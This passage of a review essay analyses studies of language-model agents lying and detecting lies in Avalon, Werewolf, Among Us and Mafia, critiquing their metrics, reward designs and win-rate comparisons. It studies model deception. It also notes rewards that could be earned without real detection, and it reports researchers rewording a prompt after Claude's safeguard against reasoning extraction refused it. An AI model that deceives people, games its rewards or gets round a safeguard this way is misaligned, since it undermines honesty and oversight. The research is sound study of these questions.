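Saad and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 225 of the games and kept 25 for testing. The model first learned to imitate the reference traces. Then, in reinforcement learning, it wrote 16 answers to each prompt, the program scored them, and training shifted the model towards the higher-scoring ones. One variant learned only the traces, and another also learned to name each speaker's tactic.

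The scoring rules mattered a great deal. The original set rewarded valid formatting, a complete set of hypotheses, plausible suspicion levels, limiting second-order beliefs to cases of strong suspicion, and an accurate list of suspects. The model could earn most of these rewards without finding the evil players. A revised set instead rewarded correct good-or-evil verdicts and giving evil players higher suspicion than good ones.

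The table shows how often each detector named exactly the two evil players at the end of a game. The researchers also tested the detectors on the 20 human games that Clay and colleagues used, and the last column gives F1 over all 82 rounds of those games. F1 here combines the share of named players who are evil with the share of evil players who were named. The imitation stage doesn't use the rewards, so its rows average the runs from both reward sets.

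| Model learns | Training | Held-out games solved | Human games solved | F1 over human rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | None | 24% | 40% | 0.46 |
| Traces | Imitation | 37% | 43% | 0.57 |
| Traces | Imitation, then original rewards | 33% | 30% | 0.57 |
| Traces | Imitation, then revised rewards | 64% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Traces and tactics | None | 48% | 20% | 0.43 |
| Traces and tactics | Imitation | 50% | 40% | 0.53 |
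| Traces and tactics | Imitation, then original rewards | 48% | 20% | 0.55 |
| Traces and tactics | Imitation, then revised rewards | 72% | 35% | 0.58 |

The best detector solved 18 of the 25 held-out games, as did Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 12. The detector has only 8 billion parameters, but it had trained on 225 games from the same generator and the other models had not. It was also the best of several configurations, from a single training run, and with 25 games even its six-game lead over DeepSeek could be due to chance. Claude initially refused 16 of the games, apparently because the prompt's mention of reasoning traces triggered a safeguard against extracting its reasoning, so it received a reworded prompt.

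On the human games, training raised F1 in every configuration but did not reliably increase the number of games solved. A random guess at the pair would be right in one game in ten, and all the detectors did better than that. Most of the gain in F1 came from naming more people. The untrained model named 1.17 or 1.56 suspects per round, depending on the prompt, while the trained models named between 2.1 and 3.1. Naming all five other players in every round would give an F1 of 0.57, about the same as the trained detectors. With the trace-only prompt, 62.5% of the untrained model's suspects were correct, a higher share than in any trained configuration.

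The choice of prompt made more difference than the training did. A shorter prompt, with less guidance on weighing evidence, cut the untrained model's average from 6 of the 20 human games to 3, and the imitation-trained models' average from 8.5 to 3.1.

These human games also help separate finding evil players from spotting individual lies. Untrained Qwen3-8B found the evil pair in 8 of the 20 games with the trace prompt, while Gemini 2.0 Flash could barely tell deceptive messages from true ones in the same games. The two models differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but a detector can use the quests, teams and votes to find evil players without judging any particular statement. Saad and colleagues mention resisting deception in their subtitle but don't measure it. Their detector names suspects after reading a finished round, and they don't check what it believed before the liars spoke.

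### Copying the previous answer

Each training prompt included the reference traces from the two preceding rounds, and each trace ended with a list of suspects. Later rounds add evidence but often don't change the answer. The reference list is exactly right in 60% of second rounds, 82% of third rounds and 87% of fourth rounds. A program that only copied the list from a game's second-to-last round would solve 18 of the 25 held-out games.

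A test that supplies the reference traces therefore measures very little. When Saad and colleagues ran such a test, untrained Qwen3-8B solved 72% of the games with either prompt, the same as the copying program, and the best detector solved 92%. For their main results, they instead gave each detector its own earlier traces, and the best detector fell to 72%. This matches the copying program's 18 games only by coincidence, because the detector had no reference answers to copy.

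But the training prompts still contained them. A model trained with a mostly correct earlier answer in its prompt can learn to repeat that answer, but in a real game the earlier answer is the model's own and often wrong. The researchers note that an early mistake can then carry through to the end. They suggest training on the detector's own earlier traces or gradually replacing the reference traces with generated ones. The problem would affect any belief module that passes its conclusions from one round to the next, including ReCon.

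### Whether the nested beliefs caused the gain

Saad and colleagues present AVCORP as a way to train detectors in nested belief reasoning, but they did not train a detector without such reasoning for comparison. Every configuration learned from traces that included first-order and second-order beliefs. The frontier models answered the same kind of prompt, so they don't provide that comparison either.

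The results suggest that most of the improvement came from the revised rewards, which score the model's verdicts and suspicion levels against the true roles. Imitation, the stage in which the model learns to write belief statements like the reference ones, raised the share of held-out games solved from 24% to 37% with the trace-only prompt and from 48% to 50% with the tactic prompt. Training with the revised rewards then raised these shares to 64% and 72%. With the original rewards, the same model learned the same belief format but performed slightly worse than after imitation alone.

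None of the rewards depended on whether the beliefs were correct. The reward for second-order beliefs gave credit for including a first-order belief about every player and for leaving out second-order beliefs about players who weren't strongly suspected. A model could get full credit with an invented account of what a suspect wanted it to think.

The belief statements may still have helped. Writing out what a suspect wants the Investigator to believe could lead the model to a better verdict, and the revised rewards would then have strengthened that reasoning indirectly. Testing this would require training another detector on the same games with the same revised rewards, but with the belief fields removed from its traces. If it also solved about 18 of 25 games, the gain would come from the feedback on who was evil. It is also uncertain whether the tactic labels helped. Adding them under the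 revised rewards raised the result from 64% to 72%, a difference of two games, and the tactic detector had only one training run.

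## Which skill improves more in stronger models

Another way to compare lying with detection is to change only the model that runs the agents. If lying improves faster than detection as models get stronger, each new generation will favour the evil side even without a belief module.

According to Ahn and colleagues' summary, O'Gara reported as early as 2023 that stronger models deceive better because they argue more persuasively. By contrast, Yang and colleagues' accusation study found that larger models were better at distinguishing wolves from villagers.

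### Rates of lying and detection in Werewolf

*WOLF* starts from the hypothesis that deception improves faster than detection as models develop. The researchers ran 100 games of Werewolf, each with four villagers, two werewolves, a seer and a doctor. After every statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it had been deceptive, and the other players judged whether the speaker had been deceptive. The speaker's answer counted as the truth.

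Werewolves made deceptive statements in 31% of their turns. When other players flagged a statement as deceptive, they were right 71% to 73% of the time (precision), but overall, their judgments were right 52% of the time (accuracy). The researchers conclude that models lie often but detect lies only moderately well.

These numbers can't show whether the hypothesis is true, because the paper doesn't name the models that played or compare weaker ones with stronger ones. The two rates also measure different things. The first rises whenever a werewolf says something it considers deceptive, whether or not anyone believes it, while the second rises only when a listener is right.

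The precision figure also makes detection look better than it was. Of the 1,711 judgments in the paper's accuracy table, 1,228 (72%) were about statements that the speaker had called deceptive. A listener who flagged statements at random would therefore have had a precision of about 72%, and one who flagged everything would also have been 72% accurate. The counts in the table give the real listeners a precision of 77% and an accuracy of 57%, slightly better than the paper's summary reports. Listeners flagged honest statements 51.4% of the time and complete fabrications only 40.1% of the time.

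The speakers' labels are part of the problem. In the breakdown by role, werewolves labeled 56 of their 74 statements deceptive (76%), which is hard to reconcile with the headline figure of 31%, and villagers labeled 107 of their 150 deceptive (71%). A listener scored against these labels could be good at finding werewolves and still score badly. The werewolves won 70 of the 100 games, the villagers won 10, and the rest had no winner. The villagers clearly had trouble, but we can't tell how much of it came from failing to spot lies.

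### Separate ratings for impostors and crewmates

In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) compared 18 popular models as of April 2025 by running 2,054 text-based games, each with five crewmates and two impostors. They gave every model two chess-style Elo ratings, a "deception Elo" based on its games as an impostor and a "detection Elo" based on its games as a crewmate.

Each rating starts at 1500. Before a game, the formula predicts an impostor's chance of winning from its own rating R and the average rating C of the crewmates:

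E = 1 / (1 + 10^((C − R) / 400)).

After the game, the impostor's rating changes by 32 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If both sides are rated 1500, E is 0.5 and a win adds 16 points. If the crewmates average 1700 instead, E is 0.24, so a win adds about 24 points and a loss subtracts about 8. The detection rating works the same way for crewmates.

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher deception ratings than other models. Smaller models and models without reasoning were about as good at detection as the leading ones. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that advances in frontier models improve deception more than detection. In another 400 games between two open models, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 won more often as the impostor, and the much smaller Phi-4 won more often as the crewmate.

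However, a difference in team size could produce much of this pattern. The formula averages the crewmates' ratings, which implies that one crew could contain several models. In that case, a strong model fills one of five seats as a crewmate but one of two as an impostor, so its skill affects the result less when it plays for the crew. A model that improved equally at both skills would then gain more in its deception rating than in its detection rating.

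The researchers compare the two ratings by drawing a line with a slope of 1 through their averages, and they find that most reasoning models fall on the deception side. If crewmates' ratings are compressed into a narrow range, any generally strong model will tend to fall on that side. Games in which all five crewmates run the same model would remove this problem.

The ratings also count only wins, and this version of the game has a time limit of 50 steps. A model can therefore gain deception Elo by stalling until the time limit or planning its kills better, even if no other player believes it.

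### One night, one day and one undecided voter

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* gets closer to measuring persuasion by removing almost everything else from the game. Its version of Mafia, Mini-Mafia, has a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. In every game, the mafioso kills one of the villagers during the night and the detective investigates the mafioso. The three survivors then talk for two rounds and vote once.

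The detective now knows everyone's role and has to convince the villager. The mafioso has to prevent that, and the villager has to decide between them. Each role therefore tests one skill: disclosing, deceiving or detecting. There are no tasks to finish, and the mafioso can't win by hiding or by choosing a victim cleverly.

The researchers model the mafioso's chance of winning, p, as

logit(p) = v × (m − d).

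Here m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at disclosing, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference between m and d. This is the simplest formula in which the result depends on the gap between the two speakers' skills and becomes a coin toss if they are equally good or if the villager ignores them.

The researchers call v detection, but it measures how reliably a villager follows the more convincing speaker, who is not always the honest one. When the detective is ahead by one unit, the mafioso wins 38% of the time against a villager with v = 0.5 and 12% of the time against a villager with v = 2, so the second villager looks like the better detector. But when the mafioso is ahead by one unit, the mafioso wins 88% of the time against that same villager.

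The study covers ten models from 2025 or earlier and 14,000 games. When the researchers fitted the formula to some combinations of models and used it to predict the rest, its squared error was 76.6% lower than that of always predicting 50%. The comparison is lenient because the mafioso won only 35% of all games, but the formula captures much of the variation.

The published win counts also allow a direct comparison. The table gives each model's win rate in each role over 500 games. In each game, one of five fixed models played both other roles. Those five are also in the table, so in each role, each of them played 100 of its 500 games with copies of itself.

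| Model | As mafioso (deceiving) | As villager (detecting) | As detective (disclosing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.8% | 71.4% | 70.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37.2% | 71.6% | 72.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.6% | 54.4% | 70.8% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 35.4% | 83.6% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 32.6% | 62.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28.4% | 57.8% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 25.2% | 59.0% | 67.8% |
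| Mistral 7B | 26.6% | 55.6% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.0% | 57.6% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 56.0% | 22.6% |

The last three models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. On average, the other seven score 11 percentage points higher than those three at deceiving, 9 points higher at detecting and 29 points higher at disclosing, which means getting a true accusation believed. Lying and detection improved by about the same amount. Some of the gain in disclosing comes from revealing the detective role at all. In 69.9% of its games as the detective, Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role, while GPT-5 Mini did so in the first round 99.8% of the time.

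Among the seven stronger models, the better liars were not consistently the better lie detectors. Claude Sonnet 4 was one of the better liars and the worst detector in the table. Grok 3 Mini was by far the best detector but only fourth at lying. Neither result could have been predicted from a single ranking of the models by general capability.

The rankings depend on the prompt, though. When the researchers replaced their roughly 800-word prompt with a 12-word one, the models' new deception scores correlated at only about 0.5 with the old ones. Speaking order also matters. A mafioso who spoke last won 41.5% of the time, 6 points above the average for the role. That difference is more than half the gap in deception between the small models and the rest.

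### Measuring suspicion before and after a meeting

Mirakhor's AmongUs-X covers 8,718 games of Among Us played by 21 models, including 2026 models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4. In 1,920 of the games, one model played both sides (self-play), and in the other 6,798, two different models played each other (cross-play).

The suspicions that players report before and after each meeting are probabilities that each of the others is an impostor, and the detection score compares them with the true roles. If b(j) is a crewmate's probability for player j, and y(j) is 1 for an impostor and 0 for a crewmate, then

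detection = 1 − the average of (b(j) − y(j))² over the other players.

The detection score is one minus a Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts. Suppose a crewmate in a five-player game gives the only impostor a probability of 0.6 of being the impostor, and gives the other three players 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The squared errors are 0.16, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, which average 0.055, so the detection score is 0.945.

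The deception score applies to impostors:

deception = the crewmates' average suspicion of the impostor before the discussion − their average suspicion after it.

A positive score means the impostor left the meeting less suspected than it entered. The table averages Mirakhor's self-play results for individual models within each size group. The division of closed models into "smaller" and "larger" comes from the thesis, which puts Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro in the larger group.

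| Models | Number | Detection | Deception | Impostor win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 3 to 4 billion parameters | 3 | 0.797 | −0.050 | 36% |
| Open, 8 billion | 3 | 0.788 | −0.031 | 35% |
| Open, 26 to 32 billion | 4 | 0.830 | −0.105 | 17% |
| Open, 70 billion | 1 | 0.834 | −0.073 | 18% |
| Closed, smaller | 7 | 0.833 | −0.082 | 23% |
| Closed, larger | 3 | 0.839 | −0.096 | 23% |

Mirakhor concludes that greater capacity improves detection but not deception. The table supports this for open models, except in the Qwen3 family, where the detection score fell slightly from the 4-billion-parameter to the 32-billion-parameter version. Detection hardly differs between the smaller and larger closed models.

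The deception score was negative for all 21 models, from −0.005 to −0.167, meaning that each model's impostors were, on average, under more suspicion after the discussion than before it. Mirakhor infers that impostors win through kills and survival rather than by changing anyone's beliefs, and that detection is "solved" but deception is not.

Detection looks far from solved when the models' scores are compared with guessing without evidence. In games with four crewmates and one impostor, 23% of the players that crewmates had to judge were impostors, so giving everyone a probability of 0.23 would score 0.82. The models averaged 0.87. In games with four crewmates and two impostors, the share was 37%, so giving everyone a probability of 0.37 would score 0.77, and the models averaged 0.75. The comparison is approximate because the shares come from the open models only, but crewmates in the two-impostor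 games seem to have done no better than someone who knew only how many impostors there were.

A negative deception score doesn't show that the lies failed, because the score depends partly on what everyone else said in the meeting. The score also penalises impostors who were convincing before the meeting. An impostor scores −0.05 if the crew's suspicion of them rises from 0.05 to 0.10, and +0.2 if it falls from 0.8 to 0.6, although the crew is much more likely to eject the second impostor.

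Self-play adds another difficulty because a stronger model's impostors also face stronger crewmates. This effect appears in three models that Mirakhor tested with and without reasoning, over 60 games per version.

| Model | Reasoning | Detection | Deception | Impostor win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Off | 0.818 | −0.034 | 25.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | On | 0.851 | −0.116 | 16.7% |
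| GPT-5.4 Mini | Off | 0.845 | −0.078 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | On | 0.856 | −0.123 | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Off | 0.809 | −0.037 | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | On | 0.822 | −0.056 | 26.7% |

With reasoning on, all three models were better at detection, and their impostors drew more suspicion during meetings. This seems to reverse Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's result for reasoning models. But the impostors may have lied as well as before, or better, and drawn more suspicion because the crewmates had become harder to fool.

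Cross-play helps with this because a model's impostors also meet other models' crewmates. Mirakhor reports the same pattern in cross-play for open models: larger models are better at detection but not at deception. However, the games cover only 74 of the 380 possible pairings of impostor and crewmate models, so different models faced different opponents.

### Help from the simulator

AmongUs-X also gives both sides a lot of help. Mirakhor added this help because agents in an earlier version of the simulator claimed to have visited rooms they had never entered, repeated each other's accusations, and sometimes confessed to their own kills. Fixing these mistakes makes the games more sensible but changes which skills the scores measure.

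When a player makes a claim such as "I was in Admin", the simulator checks it against its records and can add a note to the listeners' prompts that marks it as confirmed or as a detected lie. The simulator therefore does some of the lie detection for the models. Mirakhor presents this as a way to spare models the cross-checking, so each note might use only what that listener could have seen, but the thesis is unclear on this.

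Impostors receive a false alibi after each kill and a choice of three lies at each meeting. They can claim to have been in a suitable room, accuse a particular crewmate, or say the victim was alive somewhere else. The simulator also checks each speech before the others see it, and makes the model rewrite it if, for example, an impostor mentions where the kill happened. With this check, 54.6% of impostors' statements contained a deceptive alibi, compared with 17.8% without it.

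This help probably hides differences between models. Inventing a plausible story is a large part of lying well, and a 3-billion-parameter model gets the same menu as Claude Sonnet 4.6. If stronger models are better at making up lies, the menu would remove much of their advantage, which could explain why the deception score doesn't rise with size. The menu also offers false claims about location, which the simulator can check for the crew. In meetings, each speaker gets a part to play, such as prosecutor or defender, based on the evidence they hold. Removing this staged debate reduced the accuracy of ejections from 76.2% to 54.5%.

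The scaffolding may also narrow the differences in detection, since weak models get the lie notes too. Detection still rose with model size among the open models, so that result is somewhat more reliable than the flat result for deception. A fair comparison would run the same models with the lie menu and the notes removed, one at a time.

### Scores based on wins and scores based on beliefs

Mirakhor also checked whether ratings based on wins reflect the skills they are supposed to measure. Each model in cross-play received a rating for each role, calculated from its win rate. Crewmate ratings correlated with detection at 0.81. Impostor ratings correlated with the deception score at only 0.22, and with a score combining survival time and crewmates killed at 0.47.

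With 20 models, a correlation of 0.22 is compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one. The correlation of 0.81 is less reliable than it looks, because the rating ignores the strength of a model's opponents. With Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill, two rating methods that account for opponent strength, the correlation between crewmate ratings and detection fell to 0.44 and 0.48, while the correlation between impostor ratings and deception stayed low, at 0.19 and 0.17.

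Mirakhor also describes the relationship between winning and deception in self-play as essentially flat, but the correlation in the published figures for the 21 models is about 0.65. This is probably because impostors facing weak crews win more often and attract less suspicion, even if they are not especially good liars.

Win rates and belief scores can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Turning on reasoning in GPT-5.4 Mini raised its impostors' win rate from 20% to 25%, so judged by wins, reasoning helped the liars. It also improved the crewmates' detection and left the impostors more suspected after meetings, so judged by belief scores, it helped the detectors. The difference in wins is only three games, but the two measures would disagree in the same way over any number of games if a model learned to time its kills better.

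Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's reasoning models could therefore be winning more as impostors without being any more believable, and Mirakhor's larger models could be lying better without it showing in their scores. The two kinds of score nearly coincide in Mini-Mafia, because the mafioso can hardly win without the villager's vote. In that game, the stronger models' advantage was about as large in lying as in detection.

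## What happens when one side or both get belief reasoning

Replacing an agent's model with a stronger one changes its speech, planning and arithmetic together. A belief module allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers can keep the model fixed and give the module to one side, the other or both. The results are still win rates, though, which depend heavily on how the game divides players between the sides.

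### How numbers and roles set the balance

If the village in a nine-player game of Werewolf with no special roles has no idea whom to suspect, each day's vote removes a random survivor. With three werewolves, eight players are alive on the first day because the werewolves have already killed one villager. The village then has to vote out a werewolf three days in a row, since a single miss lets the werewolves equal the villagers in number after the next night and win. The chance of this is 3/8 × 2/6 × 1/4, or about 3%. The same kind of calculation gives the village a 16% chance of winning against two werewolves and 45% against one.

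In this example, where no player lies or reasons, replacing one werewolf with a villager raises the good side's win rate by about 12 percentage points, and replacing a second raises it by another 30. An 85% win rate for the evil side may therefore reflect the rules more than the players' skill at lying.

Random votes also explain why, in the analysis by Braverman, Etesami and Mossel, a mafia needs so few members for even odds when there is no detective. Suppose M of the R living players are mafiosi. A day and a night together remove two players. The night's victim is always a citizen, and the day's victim is a mafioso with probability M/R. So when the number of players falls by 2%, the number of mafiosi falls by only 1% on average. The number of mafiosi therefore falls roughly in proportion to the square root of R, so a mafia that starts with on the order of that many members gives both sides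 a fair chance at the end.

The exponent is one-half because the citizens remove someone in only half of the rounds. If they acted in a fraction α of the rounds, the same argument would give a mafia of about R to the power α. *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (2008) proves a conjecture about this more general kind of game, where an informed group acts in every round and an uninformed group in only some. A designer can therefore shift the balance by changing how often the citizens vote or how many mafiosi there are.

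Special roles shift the balance between the sides again, and theory is less help here. Brand (2026), in *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)*, notes that Braverman and colleagues analysed particular strategies without proving them optimal, so their results only set bounds. The optimal strategies for Mafia are still unknown, even with psychology left out. Researchers who test language models on games with a seer, a witch or a Merlin therefore have no theoretical win rate for perfect play to use as a baseline, and have to compare agents with each other under the same rules.

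### The two-by-two test

To find out which side a belief module favours, researchers need four sets of games with the same rules and the same model. The module goes to neither side, to the good side only, to the evil side only, or to both. Let N, G, E and B be the good side's win rates in those four arms. Four quantities follow from them:

- **The good side's gain alone** is G − N.
- **The evil side's gain alone** is N − E, because every game the good side loses is one the evil side wins.
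- **The net change** is B − N, the effect on the good side's win rate of giving the module to everyone.
- **The interaction** is (B − E) − (G − N). It is the good side's gain against opponents who have the module, minus its gain against opponents who don't.

Suppose the good side wins 40% of games when neither side has the module, 55% when only the good side has it, 30% when only the evil side has it, and 42% when both do. When only one side has the module, it adds 15 points to the good side's win rate or 10 to the evil side's. When both have it, the good side gains 2 points, which is 3 fewer than the sum of the separate effects, so the interaction is −3. A researcher who compared only the games where neither side or both sides had the module would find a 2-point difference and might conclude that the module does nothing, when it helps whichever side has it.

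The gains are also hard to compare in a lopsided game. If the good side wins 15% of games without the module, the evil side can gain at most 15 percentage points, while the good side could gain 85. Measuring gains in log-odds, the logit scale used earlier for belief and for Mini-Mafia, partly corrects for this. On that scale, a rise from 15% to 30% is about as large as one from 50% to 71%.

Detecting a real rise in win rate from 20% to 25% four times out of five takes about 1,100 games per arm. Detecting an interaction of the same size takes about twice as many per arm, because the estimate combines the sampling errors of four win rates instead of two.

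### ReCon, with one arm missing

Wang and colleagues ran three of the four arms for ReCon, with chain-of-thought prompting as the baseline.

| Good side uses | Evil side uses | Good side wins | Evil side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | Chain-of-thought | 15.0% | 85.0% |
| ReCon | Chain-of-thought | 83.3% | 16.7% if every game had a winner |
| Chain-of-thought | ReCon | Not run | Not run |
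| ReCon | ReCon | 19.4% | 70.6% |

The paper reports the 83.3% without naming the side. It must be the good side's, because the paper compares it with 15.0% for chain-of-thought agents, which is the good side's win rate in the first row.

Wang and colleagues tested ReCon on the evil side only when the good side also used it, noting that Avalon favours the evil side. This choice makes sense if the aim is to show an improvement, since an evil side that already wins 85% of its games has little room to do better. As a result, though, nobody measured how ReCon affects liars whose opponents don't have it.

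Wang and colleagues still conclude that ReCon is relatively more effective at detecting deception than at helping those who deceive. In their ethics statement, they acknowledge that someone could use ReCon to refine deception, then compare the first and last rows as evidence for their conclusion. The good side's win rate rises from 15.0% to 19.4%, and the evil side's falls from 85.0% to 70.6%.

The win rates in the last row don't add up to 100%, so either a tenth of the games ended without a winner or the two figures come from different sets of games. The evil side's win rate fell by 14.4 points, but the good side's rose by only 4.4. If the remaining games broke off because of a technical failure, either side might have won them.

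When only the good side had ReCon, it gained 68.3 points (middle row). When the evil side got ReCon too, the good side lost 63.9 of those points, which left a net gain of 4.4. ReCon helped both sides by similar amounts, so it would be odd to describe it as mainly a tool for detecting lies.

In log-odds, the good side gained 3.3 against chain-of-thought opponents. The evil side gained 3.0 against ReCon opponents if calculated from the good side's 19.4% win rate, or 2.5 if calculated from the evil side's 70.6%. The good side gained slightly more, but the samples are probably too small to establish a difference. Wang and colleagues don't report how many games these win rates come from, but 15.0%, 40.0% and 85.0% all correspond to whole numbers of wins out of 20, 83.3% is 15 out of 18, and 70.6% is 12 out of 17. If the batches were that size, the net change is less than one extra win.

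We can bound the interaction even without the missing arm. It equals 19.4 − E − 68.3, and E can't be negative, so the interaction is −48.9 points or lower. ReCon added 68 points to the good side's win rate against opponents who lacked it and at most 19 against opponents who had it. A high win rate for good agents with a belief module against plain opponents therefore does not reliably predict how they would do against liars who have the same module. Later games by Rahimirad and colleagues also support the forecast of a weak good side, which won 3 of 20 games when ReCon played both sides.

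GPT-4, which generated ReCon's refinements, probably accounts for some of these gains. A good side using chain-of-thought on GPT-4 alone won 40.0% of its games, 25 points above the GPT-3.5 baseline and 43 points below ReCon. Part of the evil side's 64-point gain may also come from GPT-4.

Style also had an effect. When Wang and colleagues told ReCon agents to speak like humans, the win rate fell from 83.3% to 77.8%, and when the agents also had to think like humans, it fell to 70.0%. A change of tone can apparently shift the win rate by more than the 4.4 points that the argument about detection depends on.

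The good side's wins in Avalon also depend on more than detecting lies. Some of its 68 points probably came from Merlin concealing his role better, which is closer to the skill the authors hoped ReCon would not promote.

### All four arms in Werewolf

*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* reports the only experiment here with all four arms of the two-by-two test. Gao and colleagues ran 1,080 games of nine-player Werewolf on a single DeepSeek chat model, using 700 for the four arms and the rest to test variants. Each game had three werewolves, three ordinary villagers, a seer, a witch and a hunter, who may shoot another player on dying.

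The belief module is a program outside the language model. For every agent, it keeps a probability for each role that each other player might hold. It doesn't read the full transcript but updates after particular events, such as a role claim, a seer's result, a vote or a death, using only what that agent could see. The update is

logit(new belief) = logit(old belief) + w × d × c,

where w is the weight of that type of event, d is the direction in which the event points for the role in question, and c is how credible the agent finds the source. Keeping a probability for each role matters because one event can point two ways. If a player claims to be the seer, the program can raise both the chance that the player is the seer and the chance that the player is a werewolf bluffing.

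An example with made-up values shows the effect of credibility. At the start, a villager gives each of the other eight players a 0.375 chance of being a werewolf. Suppose someone accuses Player 4, and w and d are both 1. If the villager finds the accuser very credible, with c = 0.8, Player 4's probability rises to 0.57. With c = 0.2, it rises only to 0.42. Gao and colleagues set the real values by hand and don't claim that the resulting probabilities are accurate. They say the rule resembles Bayesian updating but isn't exact.

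Agents with the module see a summary of these beliefs in their prompts, such as a list of the most suspicious players, and are told to treat it as a subjective signal, not as the truth. Agents without the module get the same prompt structure without the belief content. The module covers only first-order beliefs and doesn't estimate what other players think of the agent.

| Who has the belief module | Games | Good side wins | 95% interval |
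|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 200 | 20.5% | ±5.6 points |
| Good side only | 150 | 25.3% | ±7.0 points |
| Werewolves only | 150 | 31.3% | ±7.4 points |
| Both sides | 200 | 39.0% | ±6.8 points |

The first and last arms used the same 200 random seeds, so each game with beliefs has a counterpart without them. The good side lost without beliefs and won with them in 58 pairs, and the reverse happened in 21. A difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001).

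The next table gives the four quantities for both experiments, in percentage points. The Werewolf intervals are calculated from those in the table above, assuming the arms are independent.

| Quantity | ReCon in Avalon | Belief module in Werewolf | 95% interval for Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good side's gain alone | +68.3 | +4.8 | −4.2 to +13.8 |
| Evil side's gain alone | Not tested, at most +15.0 | −10.8 | −20.1 to −1.5 |
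| Net change for the good side | +4.4 | +18.5 | +9.7 to +27.3 |
| Interaction | −48.9 or lower | +2.9 | −10.6 to +16.4 |

The net change from the first arm to the last favours the good side, but the middle arms suggest that this isn't because belief reasoning helps people catch liars. The good side gained 4.8 points when only it had the belief module, which could easily be chance, and 10.8 points when only the werewolves had it. If the module made its owner play better, the good side's win rate should have fallen below 20.5% when only the werewolves had it.

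Gao and colleagues emphasise that the good side gained more when only the werewolves had the module than when only the good side had it. That comparison is weak, since the two arms are six points apart and the margin of error on the difference is about ten. The werewolves also did worse with the module than without it, which is stronger evidence that the module doesn't simply benefit the side that has it. However, that result barely meets the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers made several comparisons without correcting for that.

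The 39.0% win rate may also be a little high. A repeat of the arm with beliefs on both sides, run 32 games at a time instead of four, gave 30.0% over 100 games. Neither batch had any failed model calls, and the difference could be chance. Pooling the two gives 36.0%, and a variant of the module that adds to probabilities directly instead of working in log-odds gave 33.3% over 120 games. All of these are well above 20.5%, so the direction of the net change seems fairly certain.

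### Why werewolves with beliefs might play worse

The program fixes a werewolf's knowledge of its partners in its beliefs, so the werewolf's top suspects are mostly those partners. In the werewolves-only arm, the top suspect was a werewolf in 89.9% of the decisions that Gao and colleagues scored. They note that estimates of who the seer, witch or hunter is would be more useful to a werewolf.

The list could be harmful as well as useless. In 9.2% of the scored decisions in that arm, the werewolf targeted its top suspect, who was usually a partner. Some of these actions may have been deliberate, since a werewolf can earn trust by voting against a partner whom the village has already turned on. Others may have been mistakes by a model that simply acted on the list. The aggregate figures don't distinguish the two, and there is no matching figure for werewolves without the module, so this is only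 a possible explanation.

The same detail changes how to read another result: when both sides had the belief module, agents' actions matched their top suspect only 20.7% of the time. Gao and colleagues find it puzzling that win rates changed so much when agents so rarely followed the module. But the 20.7% combines both sides, and a sensible werewolf should usually avoid its top suspect. When only the good side had the module, the match rate was 37.0%. With seven other players alive, an agent choosing at random would match about 14% of the time, so good players apparently paid some attention to their lists of suspects.

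That is still far below the rate at which Karpov and colleagues' Mafia players voted for their own top suspects. But here the suspicions came from an outside program, and an agent may have formed its own view from speeches that the program did not process.

The list also gave good players little useful guidance. In the good-side-only arm, the program gave true werewolves an average probability only 4.3 points higher than it gave everyone else. Its top suspect was a werewolf 49.3% of the time, compared with roughly 37.5% for a random pick. This would explain why the good side gained so little when it alone had the module, but not the 18.5-point net change.

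Gao and colleagues told agents more forcefully to follow the list. Belief and action matched 28.0% of the time in 80 games with the stronger instruction and 25.0% in 80 games without it. The good side won 36.2% of games with the instruction and 41.2% without it, a difference well within chance. The instruction barely changed behaviour, so the test can't show whether following the beliefs more closely would have helped.

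Belief reasoning does seem to improve the good side's judgment about when to use the witch's poison. A witch who poisons a villager helps the werewolves, and the poisoning can't be undone. Without belief reasoning, witches used the poison in 29 of 200 games and hit a good player 22 times. With belief reasoning on both sides, they used it in 11 games and hit a good player 4 times. They poisoned 7 werewolves in each condition, so belief reasoning seems to have made witches more cautious but no better at finding werewolves.

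Even if every avoided mistake had turned a loss into a win, this would account for only 18 of the 37 additional games the good side won with beliefs. The real contribution is probably smaller, because some of those games would have had the same winner anyway. The good-side-only arm raises further doubt, because witches in that arm also had the module but the good side's win rate rose by only 4.8 points.

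Gao and colleagues don't attribute the higher win rate to the beliefs themselves, because the experiment lacked two controls. One would give agents a belief list in the same format but with the probabilities assigned to the wrong players. If the good side still won about 39% of its games, the gain would come from having a list rather than from its content. The other control would use a prompt written without beliefs in mind. The no-belief agents had a prompt designed around beliefs with the beliefs removed, which may have made them play worse than ordinary agents. In that case, some of the 18.5-point gain would come from a weak baseline.

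Giving the werewolves a shuffled list would be especially informative because the list would no longer name their partners. If they played just as badly with it, the harm would come from having any such list in the prompt. The paper proposes repeating its main comparison, along with both controls, on a second model. Without that, the result might depend on how one DeepSeek model reacts to one prompt.

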